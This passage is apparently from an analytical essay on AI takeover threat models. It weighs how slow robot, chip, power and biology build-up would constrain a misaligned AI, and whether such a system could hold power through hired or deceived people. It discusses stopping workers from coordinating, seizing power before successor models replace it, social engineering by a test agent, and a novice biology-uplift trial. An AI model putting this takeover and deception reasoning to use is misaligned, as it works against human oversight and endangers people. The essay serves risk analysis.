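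They also admit that resilience requires many more bodies to act than restrictions do. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to work together, and local organisations need help quickly. They write that the federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at this, and that its record on resilience has been underwhelming. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as auditing and transparency. In the months after their essay, CISA told federal agencies to protect themselves from the PHP flaws by October 29, but IT Brew reported that some were slow to install the patch.

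This creates a problem for the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to absorb AI slowly, partly because changing rules and organisations is hard, but their remedy, resilience, requires many of the same institutions to change quickly. The two positions are compatible, since a government could decide to make security a priority, and installing a patch is easier than redesigning a hospital. Still, greater confidence that institutions are slow should leave them less confident that resilience will arrive in time.

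### Whom the delays protect

Slow diffusion lowers some risks and raises others. If officials are slow to rely on AI, a system like Agent-5 in *AI 2027* has to wait for people to give it power. Patching software quickly would do little to stop officials from taking its advice. But unpatched machines and hospitals without decent monitoring help a system like Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable, which takes what it needs, and they also help criminals.

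Slow diffusion therefore probably makes loss of control through unauthorised access somewhat more likely, though it is hard to say by how much. An AI that needs many specialised chips to run a copy of itself has little use for an old web server, and the companies that own such chips can afford better security. Patching also doesn't protect passwords left in public, which the agents used to get into Hugging Face. And a system that can find new flaws doesn't depend on old ones. Most of the thousands found in the first weeks of Glasswing could not have been patched earlier, because nobody had known about them.

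Defenders could catch up by letting AI do more of the patching. Abbasi proposes systems that find exposed machines and repair them without waiting for human approval, which would plausibly remove much of the delay. But a system that can change the software on every machine in a company has broad access. If it were misaligned, or took instructions from a misaligned model, it could use that access to compromise the machines without exploiting an unpatched flaw.

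## Robots, chips, power and laboratories: the physical limits

A misaligned system that had compromised every machine at its developer would still depend on people to make its chips, run the power stations that supply its electricity, and replace cooling pumps when they fail. Physical industry changes slowly, so the slow-adoption objection looks strongest here. The length of the delay would depend on what the system needs once nobody can correct it.

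An AI system outside human control might only need to keep running. It might also want to hold power through people and their existing machines, as a human ruler does. Or it might aim for physical self-sufficiency, meaning that AI systems could maintain their power supply, chips and machines without human workers.

| Stage | What the system needs | What is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | Existing chips, electricity and maintenance | Very little, while people keep the site running |
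| Holding power through people and existing machines | Officials, soldiers and workers who do what it wants | Winning trust, converting factories |
| Physical self-sufficiency | Robots, mines, chip factories and power stations that run without people | Building nearly all of it |

An AI system can keep running without any new construction, because its developer's chips are already installed. If 5% of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years. The electricity supply would fail much sooner without its operators and repair crews. A shortage of new chips would therefore limit the system's growth, but the system would need people at the power stations from the first day.

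Holding power does not require self-sufficiency either. No dictator can run a steelworks alone, but dictators stay in power because enough people keep doing their jobs and following orders. At this stage, most of the slow steps are ones that *AI 2027* assigns to officials and armies. New machines would help the system, but it would not have to wait for them.

Self-sufficiency is different, because hardly any of the necessary machines exist.

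### The robots that exist now

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, mainly to move goods, guide visitors and clean floors, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

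Most of these machines do one kind of job in one kind of place. An AI without human workers would need robots that could repair a transformer one day and a mine conveyor the next. Companies are developing humanoid robots partly for this flexibility, but have sold few. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the federation's count of 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Many of those were not doing productive work, because the buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data to train AI. Carmakers were testing anywhere from a few to a few dozen robots in each plant. Most current uses are specialised, and LiveNews.co.nz adds that they often need a person to operate the robot remotely.

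Shipments of humanoid robots are growing very quickly. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports Counterpoint Research's estimate that companies shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year before. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

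The two research firms also seem to disagree about what the robots are for. Counterpoint's breakdown, reported by 杨 (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, puts entertainment, education, research and data collection at more than 60% of shipments, manufacturing at 13% and logistics at 5%. Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The firms probably define these categories differently, since a robot rented out to dance at a shopping centre is both commercial and entertainment. On Counterpoint's figures, only about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots shipped went to factories and warehouses.

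Industrial robots are also concentrated in China, which installed 354,000 in 2025, compared with almost 38,500 in the United States. A misaligned system inside an American company would have to gain access to Chinese factories or wait for the United States to build more of its own.

### Fifteen doublings

Suppose that 20,000 robots could do general physical work and that self-sufficiency required a billion, about one for every eight people alive. Both numbers are only illustrative. The number of doublings between them is

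log₂(1,000,000,000 / 20,000) ≈ 15.6

If the number of robots doubled once a year, the build-up would take 15.6 years. To finish in two years, the number would have to double every 47 days. Starting from Counterpoint's figure of 22,000 humanoids gives almost the same result.

| Starting number | Doublings to a billion | Years at one doubling a year | Doubling time needed to finish in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
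| 20,000 capable robots (illustrative) | 15.6 | 15.6 | 47 days |
| 22,000 humanoids, shipped in the first half of 2026 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 47 days |
| 5 million industrial robots | 7.6 | 7.6 | 96 days |

The second row overstates the available robot labor, because few of those humanoids can do useful work unaided. The third row overstates it even more, because it counts every welding arm as a general-purpose worker.

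Humanoid shipments have recently been doubling about every six months. If the number of humanoids in use grew at that pace, it would reach a billion in a little under eight years. Forecasters expect slower growth. Smart Analytics Global predicts around 60,000 shipments in 2026 and half a million by 2030, which is a doubling every 16 months. The Straits Times quotes a Bank of America estimate that shipments will rise from 90,000 to 1.2 million, doubling about every 13 months. The stock of industrial robots is growing 9% a year, a rate at which it doubles in eight years.

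The answer depends less on the target than one might expect. If a million robots were enough, reaching that number from 22,000 would still take 5.5 doublings, or one every 133 days to finish in two years. Nobody knows how many robots a self-sufficient AI would need. It would not have to feed or house anybody, so it could do without a large part of the present economy, but it would have to keep making chips, which depend on an unusually long chain of specialised suppliers.

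A constant doubling time may also be the wrong model for the early years. While robots are scarce, people and existing factories can build them, so production does not have to wait for robots to build more robots.

### The case for an industrial explosion

Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that physical production could grow far faster than it ever has. The research group Forethought has made a similar case in *The Industrial Explosion*. Binder assumes an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and thinks it could also operate machinery because remote jobs already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so people had to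 program every motion in advance.

The robots might then be cheap. A humanoid uses roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, and Binder expects it to cost tens of thousands of dollars at car-industry volumes. A $30,000 robot working around the clock, replacing a worker paid $30 an hour, would save its purchase price in wages in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This excludes repairs and electricity, and a robot that needs a remote operator saves much less.

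To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it makes all its own inputs. If the economy made only one kind of good, the calculation would be

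growth rate = (1 − *a*) / *b*

where *a* is the share of output that production uses up, including replacements for worn-out machines, and *b* is the amount of equipment needed to produce one unit a year. With invented values of 0.5 for *a* and 0.7 for *b*, the economy grows by 71% a year and doubles in about a year.

Binder's full calculation also gives a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it makes, and because factories that nobody can staff are hardly worth building. If robots could staff them, owners could reinvest far more. Even an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

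The calculation is useful because it deals directly with steel and machine tools and assumes neither new technology nor superintelligence. But it describes an economy that is already automated. In Binder's model of the transition to such an economy, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

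On one of the more optimistic estimates of industrial growth, the electricity supply would take more than two years to double. The 47-day doubling time is also nearly eight times as fast as Binder's rate of one doubling a year. Binder thinks the true rate would be higher, because AI would redesign production instead of copying 2017 methods. That is plausible, but a two-year scenario ending in self-sufficiency would require the redesign to succeed extremely well almost at once.

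Binder accepts that diffusion could delay the explosion, but calls a delay of a few years "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is fair if the question is whether AI will transform industry this century, but a delay of a few years is longer than an entire two-year scenario.

Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But an AI in that economy would still depend on people. If the remaining task were repairing high-voltage lines, for example, every factory would need the people who repaired them.

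### Converting car factories

*AI 2027* defends its rapid robot build-up partly by comparing it to the Second World War, when American car companies switched to making weapons. In early 1942 the government halted production of civilian cars, and the companies used their plants, machine tools and staff to make trucks, tanks and aircraft parts instead. They built new plants where the old ones were unsuitable. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941, and the plant reached its planned rate of about one bomber an hour in 1944.

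This shows that a rich country can redirect its industry within a few years. But the conversion relied on existing factories, millions of people who already knew how to work in them, and a government that could order companies to stop making cars. A misaligned system would need people to provide all of that. The precedent therefore supports the claim that a system could grow quickly if it already held power through a cooperative state, but we can learn much less from it about how a system could do without workers.

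Tesla is a smaller, peacetime example. The company took 46 days to clear a car production line at its factory in Fremont, California, for one that could build a million Optimus humanoids a year, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. In October 2026 it announced that production had begun. Chief executive Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026).

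Tesla cleared the hall quickly, but Musk warned investors that output would start on "a shallow slope". Engineers are still working on the robot's reliability and service life, and the hands are the hardest part of the design. Tesla also lacks the data to train the robots. Its cars collect data from millions of customers' journeys, but it has no such fleet of humanoids, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks. It expects to start delivering robots to other companies around the end of 2027.

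If Musk meets his targets, Fremont alone would go from making no robots to making a million a year in less than two years, without any government ordering it. That is faster than sceptics of robotics might expect, and it makes the first million robots in a two-year scenario look possible. But making a billion would take a thousand lines the size of Fremont's running at full capacity for a year, or a hundred factories like the one Tesla is building in Texas, which has a long-term target of 10 million robots a year.

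### Chips and electricity

Robots need batteries, chips and power, and a company that can convert a car plant may still have to wait for all three. In its October update to shareholders, reproduced by ETV Bharat, Tesla says battery supply is the main limit on how quickly it can increase vehicle production. Its chip factory in Austin is still under construction, and Tesla plans to start commissioning the equipment in 2027. Tesla also says limits on power and grid connections are a reason for data centres to buy its large batteries. It has an interest in saying so, but it is also building its own computing sites.

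Binder finds that the robots and chips needed for automation would make up only a small fraction of total output, so even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly affect the long-run growth rate. But cost is a poor predictor of how long they would take to produce. A company that offered ten times the price could outbid other customers for this year's chips, but it could not get a new chip factory built this year. The lithography machines that print circuits on the most advanced chips also come from a single Dutch company, ASML. To make its own advanced chips, an AI would have to reproduce ASML's work as well.

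The scarcity of chips matters less to a system that uses existing ones. A system that held power through people could redirect chips and electricity from other uses. For example, it might persuade a government to give its data centres priority during a shortage. That would require a decision by officials rather than a new power station, so the time needed to build power stations would not protect people from such a system.

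### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology imposes a second physical limit. In *AI 2027* and in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI causes mass death with a disease. Such an attack would require laboratory work but not an industrial base, so the time needed to build a billion robots would not delay it. The difficulty of the laboratory work would, though AI might reduce that difficulty.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants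 attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety and a short course on using AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest was in growing human cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group.

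The trial showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis combining the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is compatible with AI having made no difference or having more than doubled a novice's chances.

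The trial's estimate is imprecise because so few participants completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, so its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that AI had no effect.

Practical skill seems to have been a large part of the difficulty. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to do the handwork. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for some work but often made mistakes in tasks that depended on exact genetic sequences. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

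The models are also old. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others of that generation. They got GPT-5 only in the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. But the trial was easier than a real project in other ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

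The trial has a more basic limitation as evidence about a misaligned AI, because it tested novices who asked a chatbot for help, whereas a system with money might hire experienced scientists under a false pretext. Those scientists would have the skills that novices lack, but they might recognise what they were working on, which a novice might not. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose defences at the physical steps, including better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of access to dangerous materials. These would apply to an AI's orders as much as to anyone else's, if suppliers had adopted them.

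### Getting people to do the work

The most important reply to the physical limits is that an AI could pay people to do the physical work it cannot do itself. For ordinary work, this reply is quite convincing. Few factory workers know who the final customer is, and even fewer investigate the customer's motives. Binder expects that in the early years of a robot boom, investors would bid up the price of machinery and construction labour, and that more people might take factory jobs. People might therefore build the machines that would later replace them, for good wages and without being deceived about the job itself.

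Persuasion and deception would extend this to work that people would otherwise refuse. A Claude agent has already tried social engineering in a test, though that is far from running a workforce. Binder compares watching Claude manage a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand. An AI would have to become much better at business before it could secretly manage a supply chain. But the scenario assumes a far more capable system, so the poor performance of current AI is only temporarily reassuring.

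Paying workers also requires a functioning economy, because wages are useful only while they can buy things. An AI system that depended on hired workers would lose many of them if it caused a catastrophe that closed shops and banks. It would then have to rely on force, or on people's need for something it controlled, such as medicine.

Another reply is that an AI could cause a catastrophe that it would not itself survive. It could kill a great many people by mistake, or because its aims did not depend on its own continued operation. The OpenAI agents that risked their own runs to help the others are a reason not to assume every AI will protect itself first. The lack of robots deters only a system that plans ahead and aims to keep running. A more reckless system could do enormous damage even if it were less capable.

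### Leverage and waiting

A far-sighted system would have a strong reason to keep people alive and the economy working until it could replace them. Its dependence would also give people leverage. Binder makes a related point about governments, which have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers and so have had to take some account of them. Rulers who live off oil revenue can more easily ignore their people. An AI that relied on human electricians would also have to take some account of people, while one with enough robots could more easily ignore them.

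Strictly speaking, people have not lost control of an AI if electricians could realistically cut its power. But every dictator also depends on guards who could disobey, and a population can be unable to remove a dictator because nobody knows who else would join in. Workers trying to stop an AI could face the same problem. They would have to know that something was wrong, agree on what to do and accept the consequences, which might include losing data centres that hospitals and banks also used. If the AI could prevent them from coordinating, people could lose control years before it had a robot workforce.

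Waiting would be risky for the system too, because somebody might discover its aims and its developer would keep training new models. A system that needed ten years to become self-sufficient might have to outlast dozens of successors, any of which could replace or expose it. Unless it could design its own successor, as Agent-4 does, it might have to choose between acting before it was self-sufficient and being switched off when the next model was ready.
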